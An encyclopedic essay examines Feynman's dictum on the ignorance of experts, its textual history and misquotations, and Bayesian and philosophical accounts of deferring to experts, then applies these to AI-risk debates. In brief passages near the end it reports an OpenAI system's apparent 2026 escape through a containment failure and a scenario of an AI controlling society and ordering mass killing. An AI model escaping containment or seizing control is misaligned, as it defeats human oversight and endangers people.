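# Feynman's "Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts" and deference to AI experts

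## What Feynman said in 1966

The American physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988) said "Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts" in an address to a convention of science teachers in New York City in April 1966. People now quote the sentence in arguments about artificial intelligence (the investor Marc Andreessen put it in a 2023 manifesto), because those arguments often depend on forecasts that a layperson can't check. Some of these forecasts, called AI timelines, estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Others estimate existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The forecasts come from people who build or study AI, and from superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments but usually don't specialize in the subject they forecast. The forecasters disagree, and a legislator who has to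 act on their forecasts must decide how far to believe them. Feynman was talking about schoolteachers, but his sentence (the dictum, for short) looks like an answer to that problem.

### Lessons from a uniform salesman

A man named DeRose had picked the topic, and *The Physics Teacher* published the address three years later as *What is Science?* (1969). Feynman starts with his own ignorance, saying he has learned from teaching graduate students "that I don't know how to teach" and from having one child that he knows nothing about children. He dislikes philosophical exposition, so instead of defining science he describes learning it as a boy from his father, a sales manager at a uniform company who read about science and loved it.

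Feynman's father made his early lessons into games. After dinner he had Feynman line up coloured bathroom tiles, one white and then two blue, and wouldn't let him add an extra blue, because he wanted him to notice patterns. Later Feynman asked why the ball in his toy wagon rolled to the back when he pulled the wagon forward. His father said that nobody knows, but that things at rest tend to stay at rest, and people call this inertia. He added that if you look closely, the back of the wagon catches up with the ball, and the ball doesn't go backwards. Feynman ran to check and saw that his father was right.

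In the best-known story, another boy asked Feynman to name a bird on a stump. When Feynman couldn't, the boy told him that it was a brown-throated thrush and that Feynman's father didn't teach him much about science. But his father had already taught him that someone who knows the bird's name in English, German and Chinese still knows only what people call it. Knowing about the bird itself means knowing that it sings, teaches its young to fly and covers many miles in a summer, and that nobody knows how it finds its way. Feynman says that teachers do have to teach words, because people need them to talk to each other, but that words are tools of science as a soft pencil is a tool of art.

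He then criticizes a first-grade science textbook that has pictures of a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike, each with the question of what makes it move. The answer in the teacher's edition is "energy makes it move." Feynman objects that "God makes it move" would do equally well, and that one could as easily say that energy makes it stop. He proposes testing whether students can say what they have just learned without using the new word. A child who has learned that "energy" moves the toy dog can't do this, but could describe the spring and gears after taking the toy apart.

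Another fault in the textbook's answer is that nobody can argue with it. If a pupil says "I don't think energy makes it move", there is nothing further to discuss. Feynman's father would have said that the dog moves because the sun is shining. The child can object that he wound the spring himself, and the discussion can then trace the winding to food, the food to plants, and the plants to the sun.

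On their walks in the woods, Feynman's father asked him why birds peck at their feathers. Feynman guessed that flying ruffles them. His father said that, in that case, a bird should peck more just after it lands. They watched, and the birds pecked about as much at any time, so the guess was wrong. His father then told him that birds peck because lice eat flakes from their feathers, that mites live on wax in the joints of the lice's legs, and that something smaller lives on the sugar the mites leave behind. Feynman told the teachers, "The facts are not correct; the spirit is correct." His father, the authority in this story, had told him things that weren't true, but Feynman still counted it among his best lessons because it taught him that observation is worthwhile.

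In the last of the family stories, Feynman had come home from MIT and Princeton, and this time his father wanted an explanation from him. He asked whether a photon, a particle of light, was already inside the atom before the atom gave it off. Feynman said no, thought for a few minutes, and had to admit that he couldn't explain where the photon came from.

### The disease of inherited error

From here Feynman moves to a sort of speculative history. Many animals learn from experience, but what each one learns dies with it. Some can learn by watching others, though at first so slowly that the group forgets faster than it learns. At some point one species began to pass things on faster than it lost them, and knowledge piled up from one generation to the next. Feynman uses the word "time-binding" for this and says that he doesn't know who coined it. (It was the Polish-American writer Alfred Korzybski,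 in 1921.)

Feynman said the new ability to pass discoveries down the generations "had a disease in it". It passed down mistakes just as well, so the species also accumulated prejudices and odd beliefs. The cure was to doubt what comes down from the past and find out again, from experience, how things stand. Feynman's "best definition" of science is the discovery that this rechecking is worth the trouble.

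Feynman's best definition doesn't mention experts, and he later offers the dictum only as "another way" of defining science. The best definition also doesn't imply that most of what we inherit is false, and without that inheritance we would have nothing to recheck.

### The dictum in its paragraph

The dictum comes at the end of a passage about imitating science. Feynman warns that anyone can copy the procedures of science, just as followers of a great religion can keep its forms and forget what its founder taught. He is thinking of research on teaching, where many studies contain observations, lists and statistics but, in his view, have not produced established knowledge. He compares them to the wooden airfields and radio towers that South Sea islanders built in the hope that a great airplane would land. He tells the audience that the imitation does produce experts, "which many of you are",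 and that the teachers who actually face the children can maybe doubt these experts.

The experts Feynman means, then, are chiefly the people who rely on educational research to instruct teachers. In his opening remarks, he had placed schoolteachers at the bottom of a hierarchy, beneath instructors of teachers and experts on curricula, and sympathised with them for the lectures they had to sit through. In his view, these experts lack the science that would justify their title.

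He returned to the comparison in a 1974 Caltech commencement address, *Cargo Cult Science*, and explained what the imitations lack. In passages that Wikiquote's *Richard Feynman* reproduces, he asks scientists to report everything that might make their result invalid, and he takes his model of good practice from psychology. In 1937 an experimenter named Young tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they kept going to the door where the food had been before. Young repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor. He finally found that the rats could tell their position by the sound of the floor, and he stopped this by laying the corridor on sand. Feynman complains that later researchers ignored Young's work and ran their rats in the old way. He was therefore objecting to careless studies and did not think that research on behaviour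 or teaching was bound to be worthless.

Feynman's dictum is worded generally and shouldn't be read only as a gibe at educationists. He could be just as rude about physicists. In his 1985 memoir he tells how reports by specialists in beta decay, a form of radioactivity, had misled him. Since then, he wrote, "I never pay attention to anything by 'experts'", a remark reproduced in a set of Rutgers lecture slides. These specialists were real scientists with real experiments. But his remedy was to calculate everything himself, which few readers of an expert report can do.

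In the 1966 address Feynman goes straight on to explain what doubting an expert involves. He says that when people tell you science has shown something, you should ask how the scientists found out, because it was "this experiment, this effect" that showed it, not science in general. Once you have heard about the experiments, you have "as much right as anyone else" to judge whether the conclusion is sensible, provided that you are patient and "listen to all the evidence". People who quote the dictum alone leave out that condition. Science 2.0's *The ever-inspiring Richard Feynman tells us how to evaluate science* calls it the catch, because keeping up with all the evidence can be a full-time job and laypeople tend to underestimate it. That seems right, and it changes the meaning of the dictum a good deal, because Feynman gives the right to judge only to people who have listened to the evidence.

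Feynman says that in a field so complicated that true science has not got anywhere yet, people have to fall back on "a kind of old-fashioned wisdom", and he urges the teachers to have some confidence in their common sense. The most widely available reprint has "so complicated [as education]", but Feynman's friend Ralph Leighton added the words in brackets. Feynman's own sentence names no field, though he almost certainly meant education, since the next sentence is about "the teacher at the bottom". He doesn't promise that common sense will get things right, and he says here only that the experts "may be wrong", which is a much weaker claim than calling them ignorant.

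The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who thinks that many people with research careers miss Feynman's point, quotes the text around the dictum at length in a blog post (Lemire, 2020). He keeps the proviso about evidence but replaces the lines on complicated fields with an ellipsis, so the warning about experts reads as a general truth about them.

Feynman ends the address with a final qualification. He says each generation must pass on what it has learned "with a delicate balance of respect and disrespect", and that teaching pupils both to accept and to reject the past "takes considerable skill". In a 1955 talk, excerpted on the physics and mathematics wiki nLab, he had already described scientific knowledge as a body of statements, some very unsure, some nearly sure and none absolutely certain. A listener who learned from him only to reject the past would discard the nearly sure statements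 along with the rest.

### Reprints, splices and a misquotation

Feynman gave the talk in April 1966, according to a headnote in his *Lusten att upptäcka* (2020), the Swedish edition of a 1999 collection of his shorter works. *The Physics Teacher* published the text in volume 7, number 6, pages 313 to 320. One online copy of *What is Science?* dates that issue to 1968, which must be a mistake, because the Indian journal *Resonance*, which reprinted the piece as Feynman's *What is science?* (2011), credits the same volume and pages to 1969.

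Sources differ on whether Feynman spoke at the fourteenth or fifteenth annual meeting of the National Science Teachers Association, though the argument doesn't depend on the number. Leighton's reprint, Wikiquote, nLab and the Rutgers slides give the fifteenth. Feynman's *¿Qué es la ciencia?* (2001), an abridged Spanish translation in the Chilean journal *Polis*, gives the fourteenth. The four-to-one majority is weak evidence, since Wikiquote and the slides describe the occasion in almost the same words as the reprint and may have copied it.

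The wording just before the dictum matters more. In the journal text, which Rick Strickert quotes in *Re: What makes science powerful?*, a message to a physics mailing list, Feynman says teachers can maybe doubt the experts "once in a while", then adds, "Learn from science that you must doubt the experts." Leighton's reprint has neither "once in a while" nor the added sentence. The Spanish translation has both, and Science 2.0 quotes the added sentence from page 187 of the 1999 collection, so both are almost certainly original. Feynman was talking loosely when he went from "maybe" and "once in a while" to "must" in two sentences, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact words of the dictum that follows.

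Many people know the dictum as the second half of a longer quotation, which begins with Feynman saying that science alone among the subjects teaches "the danger of belief in the infallibility of the greatest teachers" of the previous generation. In the address, this sentence comes several paragraphs after the dictum, just before he tells the teachers to carry on and thanks them. *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1999), American Scientist's review of the 1999 collection, is an early case of the reversed order. It prints the infallibility sentence, then an ellipsis, then the dictum. Chris Mooney's *Don't Respect Your Elders* (2009) quotes them the same way.

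The collection probably didn't print the address in a different order. Science 2.0's extract from it places the dictum between the same sentences as the journal does, and the Spanish translation of the journal text also puts the infallibility sentence last. The reviewer was also stitching together fragments from all over the book to answer a series of questions about science. By far the most likely explanation is that the reviewer spliced the quotation, using an ellipsis that hides a jump backwards in the text.

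The splice makes the "experts" of the dictum look like the greatest scientists of the last generation, but in the address, the sentence before the dictum is about advisers whose science Feynman thought a sham. The splice also separates "I can also define science another way" from the definition that "also" refers to in the address, his best definition, the one about rechecking.

A different sentence also circulates under Feynman's name: "Science is the organized skepticism in the reliability of expert opinion." Quotewise credits it to him, but a quotation site is weak evidence, and the sentence does not appear in the 1966 address. Wikiquote notes that editors tidy Feynman's spoken remarks differently. That explains a missing "once in a while", but hardly a sentence that shares little with the dictum except its subject. Someone probably paraphrased the dictum using "organized skepticism",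 a phrase from sociology.

The phrase "organized skepticism" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who described four norms that govern scientists as a community in a 1942 essay on science and democracy. Scientists judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their findings, put the work ahead of private interest, and practise organized skepticism, which means that they hold back judgment and examine every claim by logical and empirical standards, including claims that other institutions would like them to leave alone. They do this collectively, with experts mostly checking one another. Feynman, by contrast, was encouraging individual teachers, who were outsiders to the research in question, to doubt the people above them. Where Merton's norm is working, outsiders have some reason to trust an opinion that has survived it. Feynman's complaint about the education experts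 was, in effect, that nobody had tested their opinions in any such way.

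## What the sentence implies about deferring to experts

You defer to an expert when you move your belief towards hers because she holds it, without having checked her reasons. You can defer fully, by replacing your belief with hers, or partially, by treating her opinion as one piece of evidence and weighting it by how reliable she is. Whether Feynman's sentence rules out either kind of deference depends on what "ignorance" means, and it could mean at least four things.

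### Four meanings of "ignorance"

Suppose a patient has an irregular heartbeat and her doctor tells her to take some pills for it.

Feynman didn't believe that experts know nothing, although his sentence literally means that. In *What is Science?* he wants each generation to pass on "the accumulated wisdom, plus the wisdom that it may not be wisdom", and there would be no wisdom to pass on if the people who find things out knew nothing. Hardly anybody believes it about doctors either, since a doctor's advice would then be worth no more than a passer-by's.

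A milder reading is fallibilism, the view that any belief, however well supported, may turn out to be wrong. The doctor may have misread the heart trace, which gives the patient a reason to go back if the pills don't help and to get a second opinion if they are dangerous, but not a reason to refuse them. The patient's own opinion of the pills may be wrong too. Feynman was a fallibilist, and he praises the good results of "doubting that the lessons are all true".

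Feynman may also have meant that an expert's word is never itself the evidence, so the patient should ask what happened when people tried the drug. This reading fits the address best, because right after the line about experts he says, "Science doesn't teach anything; experience teaches it." But the patient may not understand the answer, or may have to decide before she gets one, and Feynman doesn't say what she should believe in those cases.

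Finally, Feynman's sentence may describe what a research community needs. Medicine needs some cardiologists who doubt the standard treatment enough to test it against something else. A patient can benefit from their doubts without sharing them, by taking whichever treatment did best. Feynman's story of inherited error gives this reading some support, because a species can recheck its beliefs without every member rechecking all of them. But he was urging individual teachers to doubt, so he can't have meant only this.

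### From the dictum to "do not defer"

Spelled out, the argument against deferring goes something like this:

1. Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts.
2. So anyone who thinks scientifically about a question believes that the experts on it are ignorant.
3. An ignorant person's opinion on a question is no reason to believe anything about it.
4. Everyone, including patients and legislators, should think scientifically about questions of fact.
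5. So nobody should move their belief towards an expert's just because the expert holds it.

The argument works only if "ignorant" keeps the same meaning throughout, and none of the four meanings makes every premise true. If it means knowing nothing, then ignorant people's opinions are worthless, but thinking scientifically doesn't require believing that experts know nothing. If it means possibly wrong, then experts are certainly ignorant, but their opinions can still be good reasons. Weather forecasters may be wrong, for example, but it still makes sense to take an umbrella when they predict rain. And if the dictum is about what research communities need, it doesn't follow that patients and legislators should do the doubting.

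On the remaining reading, an expert's word is never evidence, and the premise about worthless opinions assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. But the opposite view needs support too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, reasonably asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence for what she judges to be so. A better answer than "experts deserve respect" is that her judgement is evidence if she is more likely to make it when it's true than when it's false.

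### What one warning is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI system has some dangerous ability, and then an expert warns that it does. Suppose also that the expert gives such a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 30% of cases where it isn't. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Among 1,000 such systems, the danger would be real in 50, and the expert would warn about 40 of those. She would also warn about 285 of the other 950. Of her 325 warnings, 40 would be correct, or about 12%. So a warning should raise the legislator's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 12%.

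A quicker way to get there uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the expert's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80/30, or about 2.7. The legislator multiplies the odds she started with by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (5/95) × (80/30) ≈ 0.14

Odds of 0.14 to 1 are again a probability of about 12%. About seven in eight of this expert's warnings are false alarms, but each warning still more than doubles the probability of danger. If she had looked at the system and not warned, the legislator's estimate should have dropped from 5% to about 1.5%.

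The legislator partially defers to the expert by moving from 5% to 12%, instead of staying at 5% or fully adopting the expert's belief. She can do this without understanding the expert's reasons, but she needs some idea of how often the expert is right.

An expert who knows nothing would be as likely to warn when there is no danger as when there is. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the legislator's estimate at 5%. Even if Feynman's sentence were literally true of AI experts, it would only cancel their evidence, not support the opposite claim. Someone who argues that AI is safe because the experts are clueless has removed a reason to believe in the danger but has given no reason to believe in safety. The same goes for someone who discredits the optimists and concludes that AI is dangerous.

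A warning could lower the legislator's estimate below 5% only if the expert gave it more often when the danger was absent than when it was present. Such an expert wouldn't be ignorant in any useful sense, because you could do well by believing the opposite of what she said.

This makes the 5% rather important. If the legislator got it from other experts and then decides that those experts know nothing either, she has to go back to whatever she would have believed without them.

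### Listening without deferring

In *Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts*, the computer scientist Lemire separates listening to experts, which he says Feynman advocated, from deferring to them. He doesn't claim that experts know nothing. If your doctor tells you to take some pills, he says, you should listen, be patient if you don't understand, and not throw the advice out, but you shouldn't "be ruled by it" either.

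His main evidence is a list of expert mistakes. Textbooks in 1955 said humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes, when they have 23. Fewer than 20% of geologists accepted continental drift in the early 1960s. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. But a list like this doesn't give an error rate. You would also need to know how often the experts of the time were right, and how often the people who disagreed with them were right.

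One reader, Andrew Dalke, tested an item on the list. In the comments, Lemire had claimed that every expert geologist in 1950 would have flatly denied that continents drift. Dalke asked how he knew, and checked textbooks from the 1940s. One, by the geologist Arthur Holmes, had a whole chapter on the idea and went through many reprints. Another called drift preferable to the rival theory that whole continents had sunk. Lemire conceded that he was wrong but maintained, correctly, that some people had ridiculed the theory. Dalke's checking is more or less what Feynman asked for, and it took a good deal of reading to settle one claim. The exchange also shows that people who criticize experts need checking too.

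Another reader said that a friend cited the post almost daily to support her anti-vaccination views. Lemire replied that a reasonably safe vaccine against a serious disease is probably a good deal, although it doesn't follow that every vaccine is. He had recently had two himself, after reading about both and consulting his doctor. Either he gave his doctor's opinion some weight beyond the reasons he could check himself, which is partial deference, or he ignored evidence. So "listen but don't defer" is good advice if it means not deferring fully, but then it is much less radical than it sounds.

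Lemire also admits that people who follow the path of science will play with wrong ideas "at a much higher rate" than people who just follow the experts. He doesn't mind, because a scientist's goal isn't to be right as often as possible. That's a good argument for having doubters in a research community. But a patient choosing pills and a legislator do want to be right as often as possible, so for them the higher rate of wrong ideas is a reason to defer to experts.

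The philosopher Joseph Shieber objects that people who repeat the slogan are taking it on an expert's authority. The objection has some merit, since Lemire's post opens with Feynman's Nobel Prize and his part in explaining the Challenger disaster. But it doesn't refute the slogan, because you can accept what Feynman said for his reasons rather than his prize. Shieber also points out that Feynman's other remarks are more balanced, as his plea for both respect and disrespect towards the past shows.

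Shieber's strongest objection is that scientists check claims as a community, and rarely alone. He gives the example of the 1919 eclipse measurements. Two British expeditions, one in Brazil and one on the island of Príncipe, photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test whether gravity bends light as much as Einstein had calculated. Einstein took none of the photographs, and most of the physicists who accepted the result had to trust the astronomers who measured them.

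### Why scientists have to trust one another

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a more extreme example, a particle physics paper with 99 authors. It reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. The physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups then split up the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. The experiment yielded 47 events involving charmed particles. Hardwig says that many authors of such a paper won't know how a given number in it was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it. No single author could have fully answered Feynman's question of how the scientists found out.

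Hardwig agrees with Feynman more than one might expect. He argues that a patient who has good reason to think her doctor has evidence for a diagnosis does not thereby have evidence for it herself. In his view, her learning that the doctor has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the diagnosis, and a chain of people relying on each other's word must end with somebody who has the evidence. But he still thinks the patient's belief is rational. The likelihood-ratio calculation counts the doctor's statement as evidence because it changes the probability of the diagnosis. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "evidence", since on both accounts the patient should be more confident in the diagnosis than she was before.

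The real disagreement is over the patient listener's right to judge, because Hardwig thinks patience often isn't enough. He could understand a study of how mass media affect voters but couldn't tell whether its methods were any good, and after struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he suspected he could never check relativity. He thinks a layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", which comes close to recommending full deference.

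He thinks a layperson can still rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He also ties expertise to long, systematic inquiry, and infers that experts are less likely to be mistaken only where such inquiry is effective in finding the answer. That condition matters a lot for AI, because years of work on neural networks plainly help someone explain how the networks work, but it's much less obvious that they help anyone predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Only the forecasting record can settle that.

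Hardwig gives laypeople little guidance when experts disagree. In his view, they must suspend belief or, if that's impossible, form a belief on a basis that isn't rational.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thinks that novices can sometimes do better. He starts by separating real experts, who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about their subject and can use it to answer new questions, from people who only have the reputation. This makes Feynman's sentence much less paradoxical, because only the second group can be ignorant of their subject. Feynman thought the people who advised schoolteachers belonged to that group.

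Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. The arguments are of limited use to her because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning she can't tell whether they are true. But she can still watch the debate, and if one expert rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth answers, which a skilled debater can give without knowing much.

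Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice therefore learns little from a favourable report that a drug company paid for, and more from an unfavourable one. Biases that a whole field shares are harder to spot. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its findings to outsiders to win funding.

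Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can use them because some statements that only experts can judge when they are made become easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right is very unlikely to be guessing, and can then vouch for other experts, including the ones she trains.

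This method suits some AI forecasts better than others. A prediction about what AI systems will do next year can soon be checked, but if a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about Goldman's whole approach. It grants that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves, but doubts that novices will reliably do better by evaluating the experts.

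### How many opinions are 300 signatures?

Counting heads is tempting when hundreds of AI scientists sign the same statement. Goldman shows why the count can mislead. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. Their joint likelihood ratio is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

The left-hand fraction is X's own likelihood ratio, and the right-hand one is what Y adds. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if he follows X 80% of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8. Y adds evidence only if he is more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

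In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that this isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might sometimes count, because if Y chose carefully whom to follow, a novice who knows nothing about X can infer from Y's choice of X that X is probably worth following.

Most experts fall somewhere between disciples and strangers. They read the same papers and talk to each other, but they also think for themselves. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest version of the calculation, which appears in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), takes n opinions that are equally reliable and have the same average correlation r between pairs. If each has variance v, then their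 average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent opinions has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 300 signatories and r = 0.3, m is 300/90.7, or about 3.3. The 0.3 is illustrative again, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation between opinions | 10 signatories count as | 300 count as | 3,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
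| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However many people sign, the effective number of independent opinions, m, can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation among the signers. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten signatures to 3,000 adds less than one independent opinion.

Even so, 3.3 opinions can be strong evidence. In the model in *Tell Me Why* (2025), where experts have normally distributed signals, a Bayesian adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and divides the total by the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)r. If each of the 300 signatories is as reliable as the expert in the earlier example, their joint warning should raise the legislator's probability from 5% to about 57%. She would have stayed at 5% if she had dismissed the warning as herd behavior, and become practically certain if she had treated the signatories as independent.

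The formula is about averages, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* cautions that it doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose the 300 experts are each right 60% of the time, and they all copy one colleague on 30% of questions and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between any two of them is still 0.3. But their majority is right about 88% of the time, whereas a majority of three independent experts would be right only about 65% of the time. So it matters how the experts came to agree, as well as how much they agree. This makes it worth asking signatories for their reasons even if you can't judge those reasons, because you can at least see whether they all rely on the same paper.

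### Russell's rules for non-experts

In *On the Value of Scepticism* (1928), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed three rules that require much less of the layperson. He wrote that when the experts agree, nobody can regard the opposite opinion as certain. When they disagree, a non-expert can't regard any opinion as certain. When they all think there are no sufficient grounds for a positive opinion, the ordinary person would do well to suspend judgement.

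Russell knew that experts who all agree can still be wrong. His example was Einstein's figure for the bending of light, which he thought all experts would have rejected not many years earlier. He still held that non-experts must accept a unanimous expert opinion as more likely to be right than its opposite. His view combines fallibilism with a fair amount of deference, and it's hard to find anything in Feynman's address that contradicts it.

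AI experts disagree about existential risk, so under Russell's rule for disagreement, a layperson shouldn't be certain of doom or of safety. His rule about suspending judgement doesn't apply, because it is for cases where the experts themselves say that nobody has grounds for an opinion, and many AI experts think they have grounds. The rule for disagreement excludes only certainty, so the legislator can still put the probability of doom at 12%, 2% or 57%, and she needs something like Goldman's tests to choose between these estimates.

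Russell didn't think uncertainty excused doing nothing, either. He tells a story about the ancient sceptic Pyrrho, who found his teacher stuck head first in a ditch and walked on, because he had insufficient grounds for thinking that pulling him out would do any good. Russell was content to act on well-established science because it was probable enough, though not certain. A legislator who puts the probability of a danger at 12% can reasonably do the same, if the harm would be large and the precaution would impose little burden.

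## How the sentence and its idea are used in disputes about AI

Hardly anyone quotes Feynman's sentence word for word in arguments about AI. Marc Andreessen's manifesto seems to be the only prominent text on either side that does. Many more people make a similar point about experts without quoting Feynman, including some who think others exaggerate the danger from AI and some who think AI will probably kill everyone.

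### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says he believes in the scientific method and in "challenging the authority of experts", then quotes Feynman's sentence without any of the surrounding text. He later lists his enemies. One is a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, which he says has gone on for six decades under names like "existential risk", "sustainability" and "risk management". Another is "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he calls delusional, unelected and unaccountable.

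Right after the dictum, Andreessen credits Feynman with preferring "questions that can't be answered" to "answers that can't be questioned". Feynman probably never said this. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote Origin*, found no substantive evidence that he did, although people were crediting him with it by 2014, long after his death. O'Toole guesses that it grew out of a saying about philosophy and religion posted to an atheist newsgroup in 1995. It's an odd mistake to make while praising people who question what they hear, but a forgivable one, since O'Toole published this a year after the manifesto came out.

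Andreessen gives two reasons for distrusting experts. He says they don't suffer the consequences of their advice, and he borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people close to a problem know more about it than central planners. These may be good reasons to discount some regulators, but they don't apply to everyone who warns about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was as close to the technology as anybody. He left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about AI's dangers, as a video script by jai recounts. Andreessen co-founded a firm that invests in technology companies, so a novice who applies Goldman's test for bias should discount his reassurances too.

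He doesn't apply the dictum to his own forecasts. He writes that we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff", that the world's population can "quite easily" grow to 50 billion, and that a properly free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". He promises to explain to the people he calls captured by "zombie ideas" that their fears are "unwarranted". He puts no probabilities on these claims and doesn't say what would change his mind. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is open, which is at odds with guaranteeing high employment. He lists 56 "patron saints" instead of citations, including Feynman, Bertrand Russell and the fictional character John Galt. The closest he comes to a caveat is his firm's standard legal notice at the foot of the page, under which all forecasts are subject to change.

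Andreessen also denies being a utopian, but Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Since the text is a manifesto, its forecasts could be read more charitably as hopes. But "unwarranted" is a factual claim, and Feynman's sentence can't support it, because the ignorance of experts who warn of danger isn't evidence of safety.

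### What Hinton didn't know about radiologists

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill makes a more careful case, without quoting Feynman. His *Fool's Expertise* (2026) responds to an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein kept asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. Cantrill answers that the pioneers are talking about things outside their field.

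His main example is a forecast Hinton made at a 2016 conference in Toronto. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, were on stage and nobody pushed back.

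Radiologists are still in demand. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Eight years after Hinton's forecast, a young physician wrote in The New Republic that the US had its largest shortage of radiologists ever and that patients at some centres were waiting months for scans. Deferring to Hinton also had a drawback, since the physician knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like his.

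Cantrill overstates this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. Hinton was predicting how well machines would do the job, and his latest date was 2026. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice to stop training radiologists was about the whole job, and on that point Cantrill's diagnosis seems right. Radiologists do much more than interpret images, and Hinton could have found this out by asking one. He couldn't learn what goes on in a hospital from his extensive knowledge of neural networks. Still, Cantrill picked this one forecast because it failed, so, like Lemire's list of expert mistakes, it doesn't give an error rate.

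Cantrill thinks the same mistake is worse with catastrophes, because a catastrophe usually involves a long chain of causes that runs through several fields. If you're afraid that AI will design a pathogen, he says, ask people who synthesize viruses, and if you're afraid of AI hackers, ask cybersecurity experts. They will tell you, according to him, that an OpenAI system's much-discussed escape in 2026 depended on "a pedestrian failure of containment". (This isn't very reassuring, since pedestrian failures are the common kind.)

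So Cantrill wants people to defer to different experts, not to stop deferring. He recommends a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon consulted eleven RAND colleagues for the study: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They deliberately left out AI experts. Cantrill says their analysis deserves "considerably more weight" than the forecasts from AI companies.

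But their reason for leaving out AI experts, which he quotes, differs from his. They wanted to avoid predicting how AI's abilities would develop, so they asked what abilities it would need to cause each kind of disaster. Vermeer has since argued, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that killing everyone wouldn't be easy. That is useful, but how worried we should be also depends on whether AI will get those abilities, which a virologist can't tell us.

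The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replied that RAND had missed the main problem. It argued that an AI already in control of human society could order some people to kill the rest, even with low technology, and take as long as it liked. This reply assumes that an AI could take control, which is much of what people disagree about. But it shows a gap in Cantrill's method, because experts on viruses, warheads and computer networks could each assess their own pathway correctly even if none of them had studied loss of control.

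Cantrill himself points out that US accident investigators send specialists from many fields to a crash. This is a good model, but a team sent to a plane crash needs someone who understands aircraft. AI researchers and virologists each know part of the question, and no profession covers all of it.

### "Real experts" in 2015 and now

In 2015 sceptics gave the opposite advice to Cantrill's. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said that AI worried them, journalists answered that none of the three worked on it. *Popular Science* wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Other outlets quoted Andrew Ng, who was building AI systems at the Chinese company Baidu.

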